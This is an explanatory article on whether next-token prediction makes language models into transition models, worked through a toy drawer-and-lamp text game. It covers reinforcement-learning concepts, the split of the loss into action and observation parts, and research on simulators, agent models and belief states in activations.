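# Pretrained language models as dynamics models over text trajectories

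## What are trajectories, policies and transition models?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. It learns from a very large body of writing, much of which records events in order, such as the moves of a chess game, the turns of a conversation, or the commands and outputs of a terminal session. A network that predicts such records well is, at least loosely, predicting how situations change. In that respect it resembles a dynamics model, or transition model, which is a function that gives the probability of what comes next after an action. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time, uses transition models for planning, and most of the terms for judging how close the resemblance is come from that field.

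### A lamp and a drawer

Text games are a convenient place to learn these terms because everything in them happens in writing. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) describe TextWorld, a software library that generates such games, and note that the player both acts and observes through language.

In a very small game of this kind, the player stands in a study with a desk that has one closed drawer. In half of all games the program puts a lamp in the drawer, and in the other half there is no lamp anywhere. The player can type "open drawer", "take lamp" or "leave". Each of the first two commands lowers the score by one point, whether or not it works, and "take lamp" works only if the drawer is open and the lamp is in it. Getting the lamp earns ten points and ends the game. Leaving ends the game without changing the score.

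The standard mathematical description of such a game is a Markov decision process (MDP). Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from these parts:

- A set of states. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. Here it records whether the drawer is open and whether the lamp is in it, with one more state for "game over".
- A set of actions, here the three commands.
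- Transition probabilities $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$: the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action.
- A distribution over starting states, $d_0$. Here it is half lamp, half no lamp.
- A reward function $r(s_t, a_t)$, which gives the points for an action in a state.
- A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the player got there. If the past matters, one can always include it in the state. In the drawer game, the state and action fully determine the next state, so opening a drawer that holds a lamp always produces an open drawer that holds a lamp. Other games have random transitions. Côté and colleagues mention a climb that succeeds 75% of the time and otherwise ends in a fall.

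The return from step $t$, or return-to-go, is the sum of rewards from that step to the end:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The drawer game ends so quickly that $\gamma$ can be 1.

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of steps, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. Its probability is a product in which two kinds of factor alternate:

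$$p(\tau) = d_0(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The player determines the factor $\pi$, and the game determines the factor $T$. A log of finished games mixes the results of both line by line.

In a text game, the player cannot see the full state, although we have assumed so far that they can. The screen shows "There is a desk here. Its drawer is closed" whether or not the lamp is inside. Côté and colleagues therefore treat text games as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). A POMDP adds a set of observations and a rule for which observation each state produces. The state still contains the position of every object, but the player has only the history of what the screen has shown and what they have typed, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. The latent state consists of the facts that matter but do not appear in that history.

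A player can at best assign probabilities to the possible values of a latent state, which Murphy calls a belief state. In the drawer game, the belief state is a single number, the probability that there is a lamp. It is one half before the drawer opens and either one or zero afterward. For larger problems, Murphy calls computing the belief state and the best policy based on it exactly "wildly intractable".

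Partial observability also changes what a transition model has to predict. A player who types "open drawer" wants to know what the screen will show next, and the answer averages over the hidden possibilities:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_{s_t,\, s_{t+1}} p(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, p(s_t \mid h_t)$$

For the drawer, this gives a probability of one half to each of "It contains a lamp" and "It is empty". Opening the drawer involves no randomness, because whether it holds a lamp was settled before the player arrived. A model can also learn these probabilities directly from histories and the observations that followed them, without explicitly representing hidden states. Zhu (2026) defines this kind of model in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. This is the definition that matters for text, since text consists of observations and actions, not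 states.

### Four functions and the questions they answer

Suppose a careful player opens the drawer, takes the lamp if there is one, and otherwise leaves. The table shows what four functions output at the start of that player's game.

| Function | Question | Answer at the start of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ | Which command will this player type? | "open drawer", with probability 1 |
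| Transition model, $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ | What will the screen show if the player types "open drawer"? | a lamp with probability ½, an empty drawer with probability ½ |
| Reward function, $r(s_t, a_t)$ | How many points does "open drawer" bring by itself? | −1 |
| Value function, $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ | How many points will this player collect, on average, from here to the end? | 3.5 |

The last figure is the reward of $-1$ for opening the drawer plus the average total reward that follows: $-1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 3.5$. A related function, $Q^{\pi}(h_t, a_t)$, gives the value when the first action is fixed and the policy chooses the rest. "Open drawer" scores 3.5 and "leave" scores 0. "Take lamp" scores 2.5 because the drawer is closed, so the player loses a point and then follows the policy as before.

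A value function is always defined for a particular policy. For a player who walks out at once, the value of the same opening position is 0. The transition model and the reward function are the same for every policy.

### Learning with a model, without one, and from a log

Model-based reinforcement learning, in its simplest form, has three steps. The agent first learns the transitions and rewards from experience. After watching someone open the drawer in 100 games, it might estimate the chance of a lamp at 0.52. It then runs the learned model forward to predict consequences, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. This multi-step prediction is called a rollout. Finally, it chooses an action. Opening the drawer has an expected score of $-1 + 0.52 \times 9 = 3.68$ points and leaving has a score of 0, so it opens the drawer. Agents that plan during play usually carry out only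 the first action of the plan, observe the result, and plan again. Alternatively, as Murphy describes, an agent can train a policy on imagined trajectories and then act from the policy alone.

A model-free method adjusts a policy or a value function directly from rewards, without using a transition model. Q-learning, a common example, estimates the score of each action in each situation and updates its estimates after every step. A Q-learner can learn that "open drawer" is worth about 3.5 points without representing what a drawer might contain.

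The two agents respond differently when the scoring rules change. Suppose opening the drawer now loses six points. The model-based agent keeps its transition estimates, recomputes $-6 + 0.52 \times 9 = -1.32$, and leaves. The Q-learner keeps opening the drawer until enough bad games have lowered its old value estimate. Model-free methods also tend to need a lot of experience. Murphy's example is Rainbow, a model-free system from 2017 for playing Atari video games, which used millions of frames, or many days of play, to reach a level that people reach in minutes. However, a model-based agent's plans are only as good as its model's predictions, and planning may well require predictions about situations the model has never seen.

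Both approaches normally let the agent try things out. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner instead gets a fixed log of transitions and has to produce the best policy it can without trying any actions itself. The policy or mixture of policies that generated the log is called the behaviour policy. Levine and colleagues give the example of medical records, which contain treatments that physicians chose. Offline learning suits this case because letting a half-trained program experiment on patients would be unacceptable. Another of their examples is recorded conversations between customers and human staff.

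According to Levine and colleagues, the central difficulty is that improving on the log means answering "what if" questions about actions the logged players did not take. Imagine a log of the drawer game in which nobody ever types "take lamp" while the drawer is closed. Some text games open a container automatically when the player reaches for something inside. If this one did, typing "take lamp" would average $-1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(10) = 4$ points, more than the careful player gets. This game does not open the drawer automatically, but nobody could learn that from the log.

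Behaviour cloning avoids the difficulty by copying the actions in the log instead of trying to improve on them. It trains a policy to assign high probability to those actions, which is ordinary prediction. The policy works best in situations like those in the log. A mistake may take it into situations the demonstrators never encountered and lead to more mistakes. Levine and colleagues cite an upper bound on the expected number of mistakes that grows with the square of the task's length, even when the log shows the best action at every step.

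### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before text reaches a language model, software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

Training consists of showing the network real text and changing its parameters $\theta$ so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probability. The measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $n$ tokens it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each correct token:

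$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\theta}(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

In transcripts of the game, the words "The drawer contains" are followed half the time by "a" (as in "a lamp") and half the time by "nothing". A network that gives each of these words probability 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 at this point. A network that gives "a" probability 0.9 and "nothing" probability 0.1 has a loss of 0.11 when the next word is "a" and 2.30 when it is "nothing", for an average of 1.20. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so training pushes the network towards those frequencies.

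A program produces text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. At the lowest temperature, the program always takes the most probable token, so if the network gives "a" a probability of 0.51 after a given text, the program picks "a" every time it continues that text.

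A base model is a network that has had only this training. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test such models for reasoning, uses the term in this sense. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to later training, describes the base model as "a predictor, not an assistant". A base model continues a question or instruction like any other text, so if someone types "Where is the lamp?", it may well produce a second question or the next line of a short story.

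Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further. The first step, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the same next-token loss but trains on examples of instructions paired with good responses (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Preference tuning then raises the probability of responses that people liked relative to responses they rejected. Reinforcement learning may follow, with a reward for results such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. From that stage on, the network's output is both a forecast of what some writer would have put next and a choice that receives a score.

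### One network, three descriptions

A next-token predictor can be treated as a policy or as a transition model. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) writes the ordinary next-token loss with $\pi$, the usual symbol for a policy, for the network's probabilities. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states outright that a next-token predictor naturally defines a policy whose actions are tokens. Zhu observes that when a log alternates between actions and observations, the same objective trains a policy where the next tokens are an action and a transition model where they are an observation. Zhu adds that standard pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions, meaning actions that someone sets from outside the process that wrote the log.

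The same network can be described as a predictor of the world, an imitator of writers or a policy, and each description implies a different test of success. A predictor of the world should give the right probabilities for what is in a drawer, no matter who opens it or why. An imitator should produce text with the same statistics as the original, including the bad moves, and a policy should choose actions that earn points.

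Suppose that in a long log of the drawer game, four players in five leave immediately and the fifth plays carefully. A network with the lowest possible loss on this log imitates the players perfectly, so it outputs "leave" four times in five. It also assigns exactly the right probabilities to what the drawer contains. When it plays the game, however, it averages 0.7 points out of an available 3.5. Further training on the score alone would fix this, and the network would open the drawer every time. But its score would be just as high if it had lost all ability to predict what the drawer contains.

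## In what formal sense does next-token prediction learn transitions?

The simplest way to read a language model as a transition model is to treat the text so far as the state. Each sampled token is then one transition: "The drawer contains" becomes "The drawer contains a" with whatever probability the network gives to "a". Writing $s \cdot x$ for the text $s$ followed by the token $x$:

$$P(s \to s \cdot x) = p_{\theta}(x \mid s)$$

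No other kind of next state is possible. The process is Markov for a rather cheap reason: the state already contains the whole past.

### Counting the states

A real network reads a limited number of tokens at a time, called its context window. In the simplest setup, the oldest token drops out of a full window whenever a new one arrives. The network therefore has a finite number of possible inputs, and text generation is a finite Markov chain, meaning a set of states (here, the possible inputs) with fixed probabilities of moving between them. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) proves this for every autoregressive model (one that generates a sequence piece by piece from what came before), regardless of its architecture. With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a window of $K$ tokens, there are $T + T^2 + \dots + T^K$ states.

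With 50,000 tokens and a window of two, there are 2.5 billion full contexts, plus 50,000 contexts of a single token. The context "the drawer" can turn into "drawer is" or "drawer contains", but not "lamp is", because its second token must become the first token of the next context. Each full context can therefore lead to only 50,000 of the 2.5 billion, so the transition table is almost entirely zeros.

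Zekri and colleagues also built an example small enough to write out in full, with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. They trained a small network on a sequence of 40 digits in which each digit depended on the sum of the three before it. Then they ran the network on every possible input to get the full 14-by-14 transition table. The context 011, for example, can only become 110 or 111.

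Nobody could do this for a large model. GPT-3 (2020) had a window of 2,048 tokens, and the blog post *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (2023) puts the number of full contexts at about $10^{9628}$. Most of these are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) offers a more realistic count: if only about $b$ tokens can sensibly follow a context, roughly $T b^{K-1}$ contexts matter. For a window of two and $b = 100$, that is 5 million instead of 2.5 billion.

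Tokens also drop out of the window, which affects what the chain does. The *Remarks* post gives the example of a window that contains 2,048 zeros. The most likely next token is another zero, and once that is added and the oldest zero drops out, the input is the same as before. The network therefore can't respond to the total number of zeros, even if someone watching the screen has counted 5,000.

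Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain eventually settles into fixed long-run frequencies that don't depend on the prompt. Their toy network took about 300 steps to do this at a temperature of 1 and about 30 at a temperature of 2. For a large model, however, the theorem guarantees only very slow convergence, because the guaranteed speed depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in $K$ steps, which can't be larger than one divided by the number of full contexts. At GPT-3's size, the bound becomes informative only after more than $10^{9628}$ tokens.

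### The network as a policy

Researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually describe the same process differently. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, define a Markov decision process in which the state is again the text so far, but the next token is an action. The starting state is a prompt, and the reward comes from people's preferences between responses. The transition function simply appends the chosen token:

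$$T(s' \mid s, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' = s \cdot a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The network supplies the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$. The environment has no randomness at all, and there is nothing about it to learn.

Both descriptions fit the same function because fixing a policy turns any Markov decision process into a Markov chain:

$$P(s \to s') = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a)$$

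When $T$ only appends, the right-hand side reduces to the original next-token distribution, $p_{\theta}(a \mid s)$. The same probabilities can therefore serve as either the transition or the policy. If they are the transition, the text evolves without an agent. If they are the policy, the network is the agent, and the only effect of each action is to append the chosen token to the text.

The policy description is more convenient when something other than the model chooses a token. If a person types "open" in the middle of a generated text, the chain's probabilities don't describe that step. In the decision process, the typed token is an action from a different policy, and the environment appends it as usual.

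In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) uses this construction to argue that language models are a degenerate special case of world models. Dubois defines a world model as a state space, an action space, a transition function and a distribution over starting states. A language model fits this definition, with token sequences as states, single tokens as actions and appending as the transition. Dubois concludes that the common contrast between language models and world models is mistaken, and that researchers can move from one to the other by relaxing restrictions one at a time, for example by predicting several tokens at once or by predicting the network's own next internal state. The last step, to models that predict the result of an outside agent's action, is the hardest because the data it needs is scarce. Dubois estimates that there are about $10^{13}$ tokens of internet text, but only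 about $10^9$ recorded samples of an observation, an action and the observation that followed.

The construction is correct but awkward, because its transition function only appends text. A planner that queries it with the words "open drawer" gets back the existing text with "open drawer" at the end. Anything the network has learned about lamps is in the policy. Dubois acknowledges this and describes the language model as both a world simulator and an agent. Dubois also argues that the framing predicts rich internal representations, and cites networks trained on board-game moves whose activations encode the position of the pieces. Dubois thus infers that language models should contain models of the world because they fit the definition. But a network with random weights also fits the definition, so the board-game evidence has to support that conclusion by itself.

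Rafailov and colleagues have a result that requires just as little of the model. They use a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. The optimal policy picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$, where $Q$ is the value of the action and $\beta$ controls the amount of variety. A language model picks each token with a probability proportional to $e^{\ell/\beta}$, where $\ell$ is the network's raw score for the token and $\beta$ is the temperature. If we call the raw scores $Q$-values, every language model is the optimal policy for some reward function. That reward function may be very strange, and the proof does not require the model to be good.

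### Splitting the loss into actions and observations

So far, the model has generated all the text. A more useful result is possible with a game log, which contains both the player's text and the game's.

*SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training agents over several turns, points out that the token-level transition stops being deterministic once the environment's replies become part of the text. The steps also become larger, since the game does nothing when the player types "open" and responds only to the complete command. *CAPO* (2026) formally defines the environment as advancing once per complete action, not once per token. The probability of a complete action or observation is the product of its token probabilities. If the network gives "open" a probability of 0.25 and then gives "drawer" a probability of 0.8, the command "open drawer" has a probability of 0.2.

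Grouping the tokens of a whole log like this, and taking logarithms, gives

$$\log p_{\theta}(\tau) = \log p_{\theta}(o_0) + \underbrace{\sum_t \log p_{\theta}(a_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{what the player does}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \log p_{\theta}(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)}_{\text{how the game responds}}$$

where $h_t$ is the history, as before. This is only the chain rule of probability, so it holds exactly. The next-token loss is the negative of this total divided by the number of tokens. Training on the log therefore fits two functions at once: an imitation of the behaviour policy and a model of the environment's responses.

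The four-line transcript of the lamp game below follows the usual opening screen. It includes invented probabilities for a partly trained network and the loss each line adds.

| Text | Source | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "open drawer" | player | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| "It contains a lamp." | game | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| "take lamp" | player | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| "You have the lamp. The game is over." | game | 0.9 | 0.11 |

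The player's lines contribute 1.83 and the game's lines 0.80, for a total of 2.63. More training could remove the 0.11, since the game always prints that message when someone takes the lamp from the open drawer. It can't remove the 0.69 on average, because half of the drawers are empty.

The total doesn't reveal which half of the model is wrong. Take the long log from before, in which four players in five leave immediately and the fifth plays carefully. A perfect network has an average loss of 0.64 per game on this log, of which 0.50 comes from the players' first move and 0.14 from the contents of the drawer. Now compare two imperfect networks, each with a single error:

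- One gives the lamp a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Its loss is 0.74.
- The other gives "open drawer" a probability of 0.41 instead of 0.2. Its loss is also 0.74.

Although the two networks predict text equally well, a planner that used the one with the wrong lamp probability would compute $-1 + 0.1 \times 9 = -0.1$ points for opening the drawer, and would leave. With the other network, it would compute the correct value of 3.5 points and open the drawer.

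The drawer error costs so little because it only matters in the one game in five where somebody opens the drawer. More generally, the extra loss from wrong predictions about the environment is

$$\sum_{h,\,a} d(h)\, \pi_{\beta}(a \mid h)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid h, a)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid h, a)\big)$$

where $d(h)$ is how often a history comes up, $\pi_{\beta}$ is the behaviour policy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average extra loss from using the network's probabilities in place of the true ones. A command that no player ever types has a weight of zero, so the network could predict anything at all for it without affecting the loss.

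Developers can also compute the loss on only the game's text or only the player's. For agents that play text games, *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks the game's text so that only the agents' action tokens contribute to the loss. In the transcript above, this would drop the 0.80 for the game's text and keep the 1.83 for the player's. Masking the player's text instead would train a language world model.

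### Order and missing labels

The split depends on the order of the log. Zhu shows that if each observation comes before the action that led to it, the same training objective fits a different pair of functions. One forecasts the next observation without depending on the action, and the other, an "inverse dynamics" model, infers the action from its result. In the lamp log, a lamp appears on the next screen in 10% of games, and in all of those games the player opened the drawer. The joint probability is $0.1 \times 1$, the same as $0.2 \times 0.5$ in the usual order. The chance of a lamp after opening the drawer can still be calculated. Lamps appear in 10% of games and empty drawers in another 10%, so it is one half. Ordinary writing uses both orders, and "She found a lamp when she opened the drawer" is an example that puts the result first.

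Ordinary writing also lacks labels for actions and observations. Zhu suggests that next-token prediction on sufficiently varied data may implicitly learn a "mixture of predictive models", covering actions, dynamics and interactions, with the context determining which applies. This description seems fair but loose, since Zhu doesn't specify what the components are or how to count them. Zhu also extends the warning about unfamiliar interventions to predictions over many steps.

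Stories pose a further problem because the author writes both the action and its result. In a game log, a program writes the line after "open drawer", and that line depends on what is in the drawer. In a novel, the network's probability for "and found a lamp" estimates how often writers put lamps in drawers. The mathematical split still works if someone labels the action and result by hand, but the second half no longer describes an environment that responds to actions. Pretraining data contains both kinds of text, comes from many authors, and leaves many facts unstated.

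### Simulators and semiotic physics

The view of text as an evolving state became popular among AI safety researchers through "Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. According to Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, the essay dates from September 2022, just before ChatGPT. Earlier writers had sorted possible AI systems into agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, was instead a simulator, a rule that carries a text forward roughly as the laws of physics carry the world forward. The characters in the text are "simulacra". They may have goals, and the same rule can produce a detective and a murderer in one story.

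This distinction matters when interpreting errors in generated text. A character may get a sum wrong because the preceding text made a wrong answer likely, and a different prompt might produce a character who gets it right, so one failure is weak evidence about what the network can do. The *Remarks* post similarly distinguishes "Static GPT", the function from a prompt to probabilities, from "Dynamic GPT", the process that results from sampling repeatedly and dropping old tokens.

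In early 2023, Jan K tried to formalize the idea as "semiotic physics", the study of laws that govern signs. In this formalism, a token is a state and a sequence of tokens is a trajectory. A transition rule takes the trajectory so far and gives probabilities for the next token, a sampling procedure picks a token, and an evolution operator appends it to the trajectory.

Commenters objected that the whole sequence should be the state, since the latest token alone doesn't determine what follows. Jan K replied that using the latest token as the state made the mathematics cleaner, and compared it to physical systems whose future depends on their past positions as well as the present one. The choice matters little. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* sets out the standard equivalence between a process over tokens that depends on the last $K$ of them and an ordinary Markov chain whose states are blocks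 of $K$ tokens.

In the post's main example, Jan K simulated coin flips by having an OpenAI model called ada generate sequences of 0s and 1s, with all other tokens ruled out. The flips were biased towards 0, and they weren't independent. After four or five identical results in a row, ada kept producing the same one with high probability. Any particular sequence of ten fair flips has a probability of 1 in 1,024, but ada gave long runs of zeros a much higher probability. Ada is therefore a poor model of a coin, but it still satisfies every definition in the formalism, because the definitions require only a transition rule over text, whether or not that text is accurate about coins.

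Jan K also corrected the first theorem, under which any particular continuation becomes vanishingly unlikely as it gets longer. Commenters pointed out that an endless run of zeros could be an exception. For instance, if the probability of the $n$th zero is $1 - 1/n^2$, the chance that the zeros continue forever from the second one is one half. The revised version assumes that token probabilities almost always stay below some fixed limit less than 1.

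A more serious objection is that calling this "physics" explains very little. Physics is useful largely because simple laws produce complicated behaviour, so learning a law explains a lot. A language model's transition rule is itself enormously complicated, and the text it produces may not be much more so. Most of what we want to understand happens inside the network during a single step. Jan K concedes part of this in a footnote, writing that the transition rule is presumably much more complex than the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics.

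The blogger metasemi replies in *a note on semiotic physics* that the comparison is only an analogy and that nobody should expect a one-line law. Quantum mechanics applies a fairly simple operator to a vast state, whereas a language model applies a vast operator to a comparatively tiny state, a few pages of text. Metasemi proposes patiently observing the generated texts and looking for regularities in them, alongside studying the network's internals. Metasemi also rejects the idea that semiotic physics approximates real physics, since a good predictor has to handle both a Harry Potter story, where spells work, and an engineering report, where bridges obey mechanics.

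The reply keeps the analogy by giving up the feature that makes physics explanatory. That is reasonable if the observations turn out to be useful, as the finding about repeated coin flips arguably is, but using the word "physics" adds no evidence that they will be.

### An untrained network passes too

A network that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability after every text has learned nothing, and its loss is about 10.8 nats per token. With a window of two tokens, it is still a Markov chain with the same 2.5 billion full contexts as any other network with that vocabulary and window. It is also a policy in the token-level decision process, a world model by Dubois's definition, and optimal for some reward function. Its loss on a game log is exactly the sum of its loss on the player's tokens and its loss on the game's tokens.

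To be useful, this network must also be accurate. Zekri and colleagues describe learning as trying to match a reference table that contains the true probabilities of the language. For a log of interactions, the decomposition shows that part of this table describes how the environment responds to actions. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the predicted observations approach the environment's real responses for every action that the players took often enough. The decomposition does not guarantee this for other actions, and it does not establish how quickly a network of realistic size gets there. GPT-3 trained on roughly $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens, and its table has about $10^{9632}$ nonzero entries. Almost all of those entries are therefore extrapolations from other text, and only testing can show whether they are right.

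## What does a model have to track to predict documents and dialogues?

Since almost every long text is new to a network, it has to predict from what the text has in common with familiar ones. Much of that isn't written down. "The glass slipped from her hand and" could come from a novel, a cartoon script or an insurance claim, and the best continuation depends on which. Let $z$ stand for everything of this kind: the facts of the situation, the genre, who is speaking, and what the speaker wants. The probability of the next words is then an average over the possibilities:

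$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_z p(z \mid \text{text})\; p(\text{next} \mid z, \text{text})$$

This is the same kind of averaging as for the drawer's contents, except that $z$ now describes the author as well as the furniture.

Suppose a dropped glass breaks with probability 0.95 in realistic prose and 0.4 in cartoons, and the text so far is 90% likely to be realistic prose and 10% likely to be a cartoon. The predicted probability that the glass breaks is then $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.895$. These probabilities reflect what writers do, so a network that learns them has learned how texts treat glasses rather than how glasses behave.

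The difference is obvious if the glass bounces. A bounce has probability 0.05 under realism and 0.6 in a cartoon, so the probability of realism falls from 90% to $0.045 / (0.045 + 0.06)$, or about 43%. If someone in the story then drops a second glass, the chance that it breaks is only 0.64. In a real kitchen, you might infer something about the glass or the floor from a bounce, but you wouldn't doubt that ordinary physics applied.

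### What writers leave out and what speakers hide

Honest non-fiction also distorts the frequencies of events, because people choose what to write about. If 30% of dropped glasses break, and people mention 90% of the glasses that break but only 10% of those that survive, then $0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07)$, or 79%, of the dropped glasses in writing break. A network that matches this writing perfectly predicts a break 79% of the time, which is right for the documents but far too high for real glasses. It might still predict 30% in a different context, such as a laboratory report that counts every drop.

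Writers also leave out what they expect readers to fill in. Few stories mention that a kitchen floor is hard, so the floor's hardness is part of the latent state, and the network has to infer it from the word "kitchen".

To predict dialogue, a model also has to track the speakers' habits. Suppose a parent asks a child, "Did you break the glass?", and the text so far makes it 90% likely that the child did. If this child admits to half of such accidents and never confesses falsely, the probability of the reply "yes" is 0.45. Someone who read that as the network's estimate that the child broke the glass would be off by a factor of two. The reply is an observation for the parent, so predicting it counts as predicting a transition, but the system that changes state is a conversation with a child who sometimes lies.

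Andreas (2022) made the general version of this argument in *Language Models as Agent Models*. On this account, people's beliefs and desires lead them to form an intention to communicate something, and they write text to do so. The network is given only the text. To predict that text well, it has to infer roughly what the author believes and wants, and then use that inference to generate more.

Andreas tested this on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both, contradictions included. Each article was a list of ten statements by one author, with no byline. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one piece at a time, on 10,000 articles. When it generated articles, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only an author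 who believed everything. A linear classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. An ideal reader would be right 97.9% of the time if each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. Even that reader would make some errors, because an author who believes everything will occasionally write five statements in a row from the same set.

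The inferred author also affected what the network wrote next. When Andreas started the network from its average activations for the first kind of author, it produced that author's statements 89% of the time. Andreas attributes beliefs about whether the encyclopedia's statements are true only to the author the network is imitating at the moment, not to the network as a whole.

Something similar happens with real text. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas describes, Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews. The value of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, though the network was not given star ratings. Holding that unit at an extreme value made the generated reviews positive or negative. But models of that period often failed at this kind of inference. In one of Andreas's samples from a version of GPT-3, the narrator's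 mother always made them grilled cheese, yet they never ate it before she died and couldn't bear to eat it afterward.

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe chatbots much as janus described GPT. They argue that the network need not settle on one character while the text fits several. For instance, a chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions may never pick one. It can give answers that fit many objects, and if someone asks for the solution repeatedly from the same point in the game, it may name a different object each time. In the formula, $p(z \mid \text{text})$ is still spread over many values of $z$.

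### Belief states in the activations

The formula holds for any set of texts and hidden facts, so a network can give the right probabilities without storing anything that resembles $z$. To test whether a network stores such a representation, researchers usually fit a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a particular fact from the network's activations.

Othello-GPT (2022) is the best-known early example. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists never show the board, but nearly all of the network's top predictions were legal moves, and a probe could read the contents of the squares from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board position, the predicted moves changed to match.

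A list of Othello moves determines the board completely, so the network never has to represent uncertainty about it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied sequences where the state stays uncertain. They generated the sequences with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. For each token $x$, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from one given state to another. If $\eta$ is a row of probabilities over the hidden states, the correct update after seeing $x$ is

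$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The numerator weighs each state by how well it explains the token and moves it forward. The denominator is the total probability of the token, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One of their examples repeats a cycle of three steps: a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point can work out their position in the cycle from the digits that follow.

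| Digits seen | About to emit 0 | About to emit 1 | About to emit a random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both before any digits are seen and after "1, 0", but the two belief states are different. If a 0 follows, the digit after it is certain to be a 1 in the "1, 0" case but has only a 2/3 chance of being a 1 in the other. A network that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose this difference and predict worse one step later, so next-token training rewards keeping information that matters only for later tokens.

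Shai and colleagues then looked for these beliefs in trained transformers. When a process has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and for one of their processes the correct points form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle reproduced this fractal. It emerged gradually over training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent everything to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't just a result of having 64 numbers to fit.

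Another process emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which have the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's activations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The researchers had to combine the activations from all layers to see this, because the final layer had discarded distinctions that didn't matter for the next token.

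These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network computes its beliefs using anything like the update rule. They mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts the matching-digits process perfectly without a linear representation of beliefs, so good prediction doesn't logically require such a representation.

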